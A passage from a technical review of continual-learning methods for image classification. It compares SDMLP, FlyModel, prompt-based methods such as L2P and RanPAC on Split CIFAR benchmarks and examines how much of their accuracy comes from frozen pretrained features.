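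### The Split CIFAR-10 test

Bricken and colleagues pretrained the model in two stages before the stream began. First, they trained a ConvMixer, a convolutional network, on ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet shrunk to CIFAR's image size. They then froze it and used its 256 features as inputs to SDMLP. Second, they trained SDMLP on the ImageNet32 features, lowering k during training, and reset its output weights.

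The stream had five tasks of two classes each, with 2,000 passes through each task to encourage forgetting. The scores are averages over five random class splits. A second test divided CIFAR-100 into 50 tasks, with 500 passes through each and three seeds. The table gives final accuracy in percent. For the smaller SDMLP, it shows the better result from two values of k.

| Method | Needs boundaries? | CIFAR-10, 1,000 units | CIFAR-10, 10,000 units | CIFAR-100, 1,000 units | CIFAR-100, 10,000 units |
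|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU network | No | – | 21 | – | – |
| Dropout | No | 21 | – | – | – |
| Top-K without the other constraints | No | 29 | – | 11 | – |
| EWC | Yes | 67 | 65 | 12 | 16 |
| MAS | Yes | 69 | 67 | 24 | 40 |
| SDMLP | No | 70 | 71 | 39 | 43 |
| FlyModel | No | 70 | 82 | 36 | 58 |
| SDMLP with EWC | Yes | 83 | 86 | 42 | 51 |
| Joint training | – | 93 | 93 | – | 72 |

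SDMLP is only slightly more accurate than MAS in three of the four columns, but it doesn't need task boundaries. Adding EWC to SDMLP gives the best CIFAR-10 score, 86%, but EWC requires those boundaries. With 10,000 units, the FlyModel beats SDMLP by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on CIFAR-100, although it trains on each image only once. Because SDMLP makes repeated passes over the current task's images, a deployed learner would have to store them.

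EWC does far better on CIFAR-10 in Bricken and colleagues' tests than in most class-incremental tests. They softened the network's probabilities when estimating weight importance, which addresses EWC's weakness with images the network classifies confidently, a problem Liu and Chang later analysed. On handwritten digits, this change and a better penalty strength raised EWC's accuracy from 19.8% to 63.2%.

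The ablations used 1,000 units with k = 10:

| Change to SDMLP | Final accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 63 |
| Negative weights allowed | 57 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 54 |
| Top-K without the subtraction | 38 |
| No gradual lowering of k | 35 |
| Adam | 23 |
| RMSProp | 20 |
| No scaling to length 1 | 20 |
| Bias terms in the hidden layer | 20 |
| Bias terms in the output layer | 20 |

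A network that correctly classifies only the last two classes scores at most 20%, so several of these changes bring back complete forgetting. The paper describes every component as necessary, but this is too strong for the ban on negative weights, since allowing them lowers the score by only 6 points. The output biases fail because training raises them for the current classes at the expense of the old ones.

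### Activity regularisation

Lässig, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues argue in *Bio-inspired, task-free continual learning through activity regularization* (2023) that both the input and feedback from the output should determine which units are active. Their method builds on deep feedback control, in which an error signal from the output adjusts the activity of every layer until the network gives the right answer. The weights then change so that the input alone would produce that activity next time.

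While the network settles, the method silences a growing share of units in each layer. It chooses them by their combined response to the image and the error signal, so two images are more likely to share units if they look alike or have the same label. Connections within each layer also scale each unit's activity up or down relative to the others:

$$v_i = W_i r_{i-1} \odot \sigma\big(R_i\,|r_i|\big)$$

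Here $r_{i-1}$ is the output of the layer below, $R_i$ holds the connections within the layer, σ gives a factor between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies unit by unit. Training strengthens the inhibition from active units to silenced ones, which helps the same group of units win again. At test time, the network runs an ordinary forward pass.

The algorithm uses no task information in training or testing. On class-incremental Split-MNIST, which has five tasks of two digits each, it had higher peak accuracy than ordinary backpropagation, EWC and synaptic intelligence, and higher average accuracy over each method's best six neighbouring learning rates. EWC and synaptic intelligence are easy to beat in this test because they barely improve on fine-tuning. Lässig and colleagues also found that neither sparsity nor the connections within layers helped much alone, though they tested this on the easier odd-or-even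 version of the task. The gains shrank when a stream mixed different datasets.

### How much comes from the pretrained inputs?

Most of the accuracy on CIFAR depends on the frozen ConvMixer features. The run that Bricken and colleagues describe as having no pretraining still uses these features and skips only the second stage of pretraining. Without that stage, SDMLP's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% with 1,000 units but rose from 71% to 77% with 10,000.

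On raw pixels, the accuracy of SDMLP with 10,000 units fell to 42% on CIFAR-10, even after pretraining on ImageNet32 pixels. This roughly matches streaming linear discriminant analysis on pixels, which needs one pass and no pretraining, and is well below RanDumb. Joint-training accuracy also fell, from 93% to 53%, so SDMLP kept between three-quarters and four-fifths of the joint score in both cases. The sparse layer limits forgetting, but the accuracy that joint training can reach depends largely on the features.

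The FlyModel's two CIFAR-100 scores support the same conclusion. It reached 41% on the ResNet-18 features and 58% on the ConvMixer features, where it used half as many units. The number of tasks cannot explain the difference, because training order does not affect the final weights. Joint training improved by a similar amount with the change of features, from about 54% to 72%.

On handwritten digits, which are easy enough to learn from pixels without pretraining, the FlyModel scored 91% and SDMLP 69%, compared with 99% for joint training. With 10,000 units, SDMLP scored 53%, worse than with 1,000.

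SDMLP also needs its input features to stay fixed. When Bricken and colleagues trained it together with the ConvMixer, many units died and the network failed to learn continually. They suspect the changing features caused this. Sparsity therefore hasn't solved feature drift, which the CIFAR experiments avoid by freezing the ConvMixer.

*Dendritic Self-Organizing Maps for Continual Learning* (Pinitas, Chavlis and Poirazi, 2021) describes a method that learns directly from images. It cuts each image into patches and gives each patch position its own map of prototype units. The unit most similar to a patch moves towards it, along with its neighbours on the map, and the method counts how often each unit is the closest match for each class. The paper reports better results than several continual-learning methods on Split CIFAR-10. However, the prototypes keep moving, so old counts can become outdated,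 much as class means can when the network changes.

### What later work has confirmed

Later papers provide little independent confirmation of SDMLP's scores. *Distillation-Guided Structural Transfer for Continual Learning Beyond Sparse Distributed Memory* (2025) extends SDMLP and lists it at 71% on CIFAR-10 and 53% on handwritten digits, the same as in the original paper. For CIFAR-100 in 50 tasks, it lists 32% with 10,000 units, while the original reports 43%. The original reports 32% with 1,000 units and k = 1, so the later figure may be a copying error rather than a failed replication.

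*Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) tests another sparse approach in a single pass without task boundaries, but it takes its SDMLP and FlyModel scores from the original SDMLP paper. It also states that the FlyModel needs task boundaries, but the update rule above doesn't need them.

*Stochastic Engrams for Efficient Continual Learning* (Aguilar, Herbozo Contreras and Kavehei, 2025) reran SDMLP and reports its worst results. SDMLP scored 14.5% on class-incremental Split-MNIST, compared with 53% to 69% in the original paper. On CIFAR-100 it scored 1.00% with both ten and twenty tasks, with no variation over six runs. A network that gives every image the same label would get this score, so training probably failed altogether. The rerun is not a close replication, since it trained for 20 passes per task, whereas the original used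 500 on digits and CIFAR-100. It does show that SDMLP can be fragile outside its original training setup.

Aguilar and colleagues propose a sparse network in which a small encoder selects about 20% of the units for each image. It scored 72.7% on Split-MNIST but only 9.7% on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, even with 2,000 stored images. They describe the network as unaware of task changes, but their training procedure saves normalisation statistics at the end of each task and reloads them for "task-specific inference". The Split-MNIST score is therefore not clear evidence of learning without task information.

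*Episodic looking* has the most useful comparison, because it tests SDMLP, the FlyModel and class means on the same frozen features. It pretrained a ResNet-18 on 40 CIFAR-100 classes, then added new kinds of animal or object to broad categories already learned, such as fish. Averaged over four pairs of categories, SDMLP scored 81.3%, class means 80.8% and the FlyModel 80.7%. These results give no sign that a sparse layer improves much on class means, but the test is domain-incremental and only requires choosing between two categories, so larger differences could appear with a hundred classes.

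The paper also proposes its own sparse method and attributes the method's limits to the frozen features. When the method had to distinguish aquatic mammals from fish, almost all its forgetting came from confusing sharks with dolphins and whales. A sparse code does little to prevent such mistakes because, by the earlier formula, two inputs with a similarity of 0.95 share about 80% of their active units even when only 1% of the layer is active.

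## How much of the success comes from a pretrained network?

On CIFAR-100, most of the success comes from the pretrained network. CIRCLE's class statistics reach 45.3% accuracy on random features, while similar statistics on a large pretrained network reach 87% to 89%, also without replay or task boundaries. Prompts and adapters, which are small add-ons that keep training during the stream, have so far added at most a few points.

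Pretraining doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) froze a pretrained network and trained an ordinary head on CIFAR-100, one task after another. Final accuracy was 17.7%. A method still needs a head that training on later classes cannot overwrite.

### How prompts and adapters adjust a frozen network

Most of these methods use ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. It cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 square patches and turns each into a vector of 768 numbers, called a token. Each self-attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token, then updates each token with an average of all the values, weighted by how well its query matches each key. An extra "class token" gathers information from the whole image, and its final vector usually serves as the image's features. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide,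 so experimenters enlarge them sevenfold, and each patch spans just over two of the original pixels in each direction.

A prompt is a short run of extra tokens whose numbers the learner can train. In the form called prefix tuning, the prompt supplies extra keys $p_K$ and values $p_V$ to a layer:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[p_K;K]^\top}{\sqrt{D}}\right)[p_V;V]$$

Here Q, K and V hold the image's queries, keys and values, D is their length, and the semicolons join lists end to end. The network's own weights never change, but the prompt alters the features it produces.

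L2P, the method of *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning*, keeps a pool of ten prompts, each with a trainable key of its own for looking it up. It handles a CIFAR-100 image as follows:

1. Run the image through the frozen network without prompts and use the resulting features as a query.
2. Choose the five prompts whose keys are closest to the query.
3. Put those prompts in front of the image's tokens and run the network again.
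4. Update the chosen prompts and the head to lower the cross-entropy loss, and move the chosen keys closer to the query.

The pool contains 46,080 trainable parameters, about 0.05% of the network's size. None of the four steps needs a task boundary. An optional fifth step discourages prompts that were used often in earlier tasks, but the L2P paper used it only on a mixture of five datasets.

L2P and DualPrompt use task identity in the classifier head. *CODA-Prompt* (2022) notes that neither method updates the scores of earlier tasks' classes while training on a new task. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, fine-tuning scored 9.9% with an ordinary head and 49.9% with the same classifier implementation as L2P and DualPrompt.

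*DualPrompt* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also divides the prompts themselves by task. All tasks share one prompt, and each task adds another with its own key. The method selects the task-specific prompt by task identity in training and by the nearest key at test time. The paper assumes clear and sudden task boundaries.

Low-rank adapters change the network's weight matrices instead of its tokens. The learner keeps a pretrained matrix $W_0$ frozen and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

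$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a 768 by 768 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, B and A together contain 12,288 numbers, about 2% of the 589,824 in $W_0$.

| Method | Steps that use task identity or boundaries | Can labels in the current batch replace them? |
|---|---|---|
| L2P | Leaves old tasks' classes out of head updates | Yes, approximately |
| DualPrompt | Does the same, and trains one prompt and key per task | Only for the head |
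| CODA-Prompt | Does the same, then freezes old prompt components and adds new ones | Only for the head |
| Adapters of Wu and colleagues | Trains one adapter per task and compares it with a copy of the old network | No |
| InfLoRA | Merges the adapter into the frozen weights after each task and updates a record of protected directions | No |

The InfLoRA entry follows the description in *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026). A single adapter trained throughout the stream would need no task boundaries, but the features would drift.

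### One pass without boundaries

In October 2025, Wang, Deng and colleagues tested prompt methods without giving any method task boundaries. Only the replay baseline stored images. They divided CIFAR-100 into ten groups of ten classes and presented each image once, in batches of ten. All methods used the same frozen ViT-B/16, and the scores are averages over three runs with different seeds and class splits.

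They repeated the test with two sets of pretrained weights. The first came from supervised training on ImageNet-21K, a labelled image collection with about 21,000 categories. The second came from training on the smaller ImageNet-1K with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels.

| Method | Stored images | Final accuracy, supervised weights (%) | Final accuracy, DINO weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
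| LwF | 0 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| L2P | 0 | 29.8 | 11.4 |
| DualPrompt | 0 | 30.1 | 14.8 |
| Replay | 200, or 500 with DINO | 53.6 | 48.7 |
| Class means | 0 | 66.8 | 51.9 |
| Class-level prompts with class means | 0 | 71.2 | 55.3 |

Class means beat replay by 13 points with the supervised weights, although 200 images is a small store for a hundred classes.

The last row shows the paper's own method. When a new label appears, the learner creates a prompt, a key and a class mean for it. Training adjusts the prompt so that an image's features move towards the mean and images of its own class, and away from those of other classes in the batch. At test time, the learner uses the prompt with the nearest key and predicts the class with the nearest mean.

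The prompts improve on plain class means by 4.4 points, and this benefit may come from adjusting the network generally to small images that have been enlarged. The prompts probably don't store separate knowledge about each class. The key selects the right class's prompt for only 0.77% of test images, about the same as choosing at random among a hundred. Supplying the right prompt every time raised accuracy only from 70.0% to 71.4%, so the prompts seem largely interchangeable.

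*Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* supports this reading. In its test on a blurry CIFAR-100 stream, choosing among ten prompts at random scored 81.9%, compared with 82.1% for choosing with learned keys. It also found that DualPrompt selects the prompt for the correct task less than half the time.

### Why L2P scored 83.8% in one test and 29.8% in another

L2P's published score on ten CIFAR-100 tasks is 54 points higher than the one Wang, Deng and colleagues measured. Two other tests help to explain the difference:

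| Test of L2P | Passes | Batch size | Stream | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P paper, main test | 5 per task | 128 | Ten separate tasks | 83.8 |
| L2P paper, gradual test | 1 | 128 | Gaussian-scheduled | 88.3 |
| Si-Blurry | 1 | 32 | Half the classes blurry | 41.6 |
| Wang, Deng and colleagues | 1 | 10 | Ten separate groups | 29.8 |

The drop from 83.8% to 29.8% shows that L2P's published accuracy depends on the training setup. The drop doesn't measure how much task boundaries help, because the number of passes and the batch size also changed, and the learning rate may have changed too.

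A single pass is unlikely to be the main cause. L2P reached 88.3% in one pass on the gradual stream, although the L2P paper suggests that smoother changes made that stream easier. The forgetting score that Wang, Deng and colleagues measured also implies that L2P's best accuracy on each group averaged about 92%, so it learned the new classes before forgetting them.

The head is the more likely cause. Wang, Deng and colleagues removed everything that depended on task identity, including the mechanism that trained the head's weights separately for each task. A comparable change lowered the score of SinglePrompt, the method proposed in *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?*, from 87.5% to 51.8% when it stopped masking the classes absent from each batch.

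A strict learner may use that mask. In this stream, a batch of ten images contains 6.5 of the group's ten classes on average, so the labels alone are a good substitute for task identity. *From Offline to Online Memory-Free and Task-Free Continual Learning via Fine-Grained Hypergradients* (2025) used batch-wise masking to adapt L2P, DualPrompt and two similar methods to online learning. The 29.8% therefore probably understates what L2P can do under both bans.

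A weakness of masking is that it never trains the head to score a new class above the old ones, as the earlier cat and dog example showed. Pretrained features probably reduce the damage because they place images of different classes far apart before the stream begins.

### Plain class means do almost as well as L2P

L2P's prompts may contribute little even to the published 83.8%. In *RanPAC*, McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023) measured 83.4% using plain class means on a frozen ViT-B/16, which requires only one pass through the data and no task boundaries. L2P's prompts, extra passes and protected head together added only 0.4 points in this comparison.

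The 83.4% is also 17 points above the class-mean score of Wang, Deng and colleagues, who also describe their network as a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Image order and batch size don't affect class means, so the stream cannot explain the gap. The two tests must have differed in the exact weights, how the images were prepared or how the classifier measured distance. This difference changed accuracy almost four times as much as the class-level prompts did. Scores on pretrained networks with the same description are comparable only if the papers name the exact weights and include a class-mean baseline.

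### Better statistics on the same features

RanPAC keeps the network frozen and improves the head. It multiplies the 768 features f by a fixed random matrix R to get 10,000 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero, and applies the ridge regression described earlier to the result:

$$h = \max(0,\; R^\top f)$$

Setting negative numbers to zero is essential. A linear classifier on f can only add up separate evidence from each feature, whereas each entry of h responds to a combination of features. When McDonnell and colleagues left this step out in a test on ImageNet-R, the projection brought no improvement. The projection also has to be large to help. On CIFAR-100, ridge regression on the original features reached 87.0% accuracy, compared with 71.6% using 100 random units, 86.8% using 1,250 and 88.8% using 10,000.

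They tested the same heads on several frozen networks, including CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, and two ResNets, which are convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet.

| Frozen network | Class means (%) | Ridge regression (%) | Random projection and ridge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 61.5 | 73.3 | 75.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 70.1 | 77.8 | 79.7 |
| CLIP transformer | 77.1 | 80.9 | 85.0 |
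| ViT-B/16 | 83.4 | 87.0 | 89.0 |

A better head reduces how much the choice of network matters, but doesn't make it irrelevant. The best and worst networks differ by 22 points with class means and by 13.5 with the random projection.

RanPAC's best-known score, 92.2%, relies on two steps that require task boundaries. First, RanPAC trains a small adapter on the first task and then freezes it. The benefit depends on how many classes that task contains, and final accuracy was 92.4% with five tasks but 90.8% with twenty. Second, RanPAC resets the strength of the ridge penalty after each task, using part of that task's data to choose it.

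A strict learner can drop both steps at little cost. Without the adapter, RanPAC scores 89.0% however the classes are divided. Fixing the penalty in advance gave 88.8%. McDonnell and colleagues also ran this version on Gaussian-scheduled CIFAR-100, where it finished with the same accuracy as on ten separate tasks. (The learner could instead train the adapter on a fixed number of early images, as they suggest, but a sharply divided stream would then limit it to whichever classes came first.)

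Full fine-tuning of the same kind of network on all classes together reached 93.8%, about five points more than the boundary-free version. CIRCLE scored 28 points below joint training. RanPAC's matrix of feature products takes about 400 megabytes during training, more than twice the size of the CIFAR-100 training set.

### The best recent prompt methods

Two recent methods train prompts without replay or task boundaries and come much closer to RanPAC. MISA, from *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025), prepares its prompts in an extra training session before the stream begins and masks absent classes during the stream. SinglePrompt (2026) drops prompt selection and trains one prompt in each of the network's first five layers. It uses the same kind of mask and scores classes by cosine similarity, so the length of a class's weight vector doesn't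 affect its score.

| Method | Year | Sharply divided stream (%) | Si-Blurry (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level prompts with class means | 2025 | 71.2 | – |
| MISA | 2025 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| SinglePrompt | 2026 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| RanPAC without its adapter | 2023 | 89.0 | same by design |

These are final accuracies on CIFAR-100 after one pass through the data with a pretrained ViT-B/16. The MISA and SinglePrompt scores come from the SinglePrompt paper, which averages SinglePrompt's scores over five seeds. MISA had already beaten the previous best method by 18 points on Si-Blurry. SinglePrompt gains little from replay, since storing 500 images lowered its Si-Blurry score to 85.6% and storing 2,000 raised it to 88.3%.

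RanPAC's two-point lead over SinglePrompt could come from a difference in pretrained weights. The main comparison in the SinglePrompt paper has no class-mean baseline, so we can't tell whether SinglePrompt is much better than class means on the same network. On ImageNet-R, SinglePrompt scored 58.9%, while McDonnell and colleagues got 61.2% from plain class means, though the two results may also have used different pretrained weights.

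RanPAC is also the safer choice when the order of the classes is unknown. McDonnell and colleagues tested it without its adapter on CIFAR-100 and got the same final accuracy for all three class orders. By contrast, L2P's Si-Blurry score had a standard deviation of about 13 points, and Lai and colleagues found a gap of up to 20 points between class orders for HiDe-Prompt.

### Does the network already know CIFAR's classes?

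ImageNet contains many of the same kinds of animals, vehicles and household objects as CIFAR. Critics can therefore object that a pretrained learner is attaching labels to concepts it already has rather than learning new classes.

The most direct evidence comes from a test of CLIP on CIFAR-100, in which most of the final accuracy existed before the stream began. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing the picture's features with those of the written class names. McDonnell and colleagues measured 68.6% accuracy this way, without any CIFAR training images. Adding a random projection and ridge regression trained on the full stream raised accuracy to 77.5%.

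The ranking of networks also changes with the subject of the pictures. On CIFAR-100, a class-mean classifier scored 83.4% with ViT-B/16 and 77.1% with CLIP. On Stanford Cars, which contains photographs of 196 car models, it scored 37.7% with ViT-B/16 and 85.6% with CLIP. McDonnell and colleagues suspect that CLIP's pretraining data included very similar car pictures. Because the classifier was the same, the 48-point difference on cars comes from the networks and isn't evidence about continual learning.

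The DINO results support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Class means scored 15 points lower with DINO than with the supervised weights on CIFAR-100, but only 2 points lower on ImageNet-R. All of ImageNet-R's classes are in ImageNet-1K, so DINO's pretraining included photographs of every one, whereas ImageNet-21K covers CIFAR-100's classes more fully than ImageNet-1K does. Overlap between the pretraining and test classes would produce this pattern, but so might the loss of labels in pretraining or a difference in how well the two networks handle enlarged, blurry pictures.

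Some researchers prefer ImageNet-R as a harder test. *CODA-Prompt* describes ImageNet-R's images as far from the pretraining data, and *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for continual learning, argues that CIFAR-100 is too simple to separate methods built on vision transformers. But ImageNet-R changes the style of the pictures and keeps ImageNet's classes, so the objection about known concepts still applies.

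Removing overlapping classes before pretraining makes the starting point fairer. Kim and colleagues, who developed the MORE method, removed 389 of ImageNet-1K's classes because they resembled classes in CIFAR or Tiny ImageNet, and pretrained a transformer on the other 611. But we can't tell from that network's score alone how much the overlap helped, because removing the classes also left it with fewer images and less variety. The right comparison is with a second network pretrained after removing 389 classes at random.

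The usual reply is that deployed systems start from pretrained networks anyway. Someone building a photo-sorting program would choose the best network available, and it would help if that network already recognised cats. Overlap is then an advantage, and the remaining problem is to add labels without losing old ones. The 17.7% for an ordinary head is evidence that this problem is real.

The reply is weaker for classes that the pretrained network separates poorly. On Stanford Cars, RanPAC without its adapter scored 66.0% with ViT-B/16, while full fine-tuning on all the classes together scored 86.9%. The gap is 21 points, compared with 5 on CIFAR-100, even though cars are common in ordinary photographs. Frozen features look nearly sufficient on CIFAR-100 partly because its classes are familiar.
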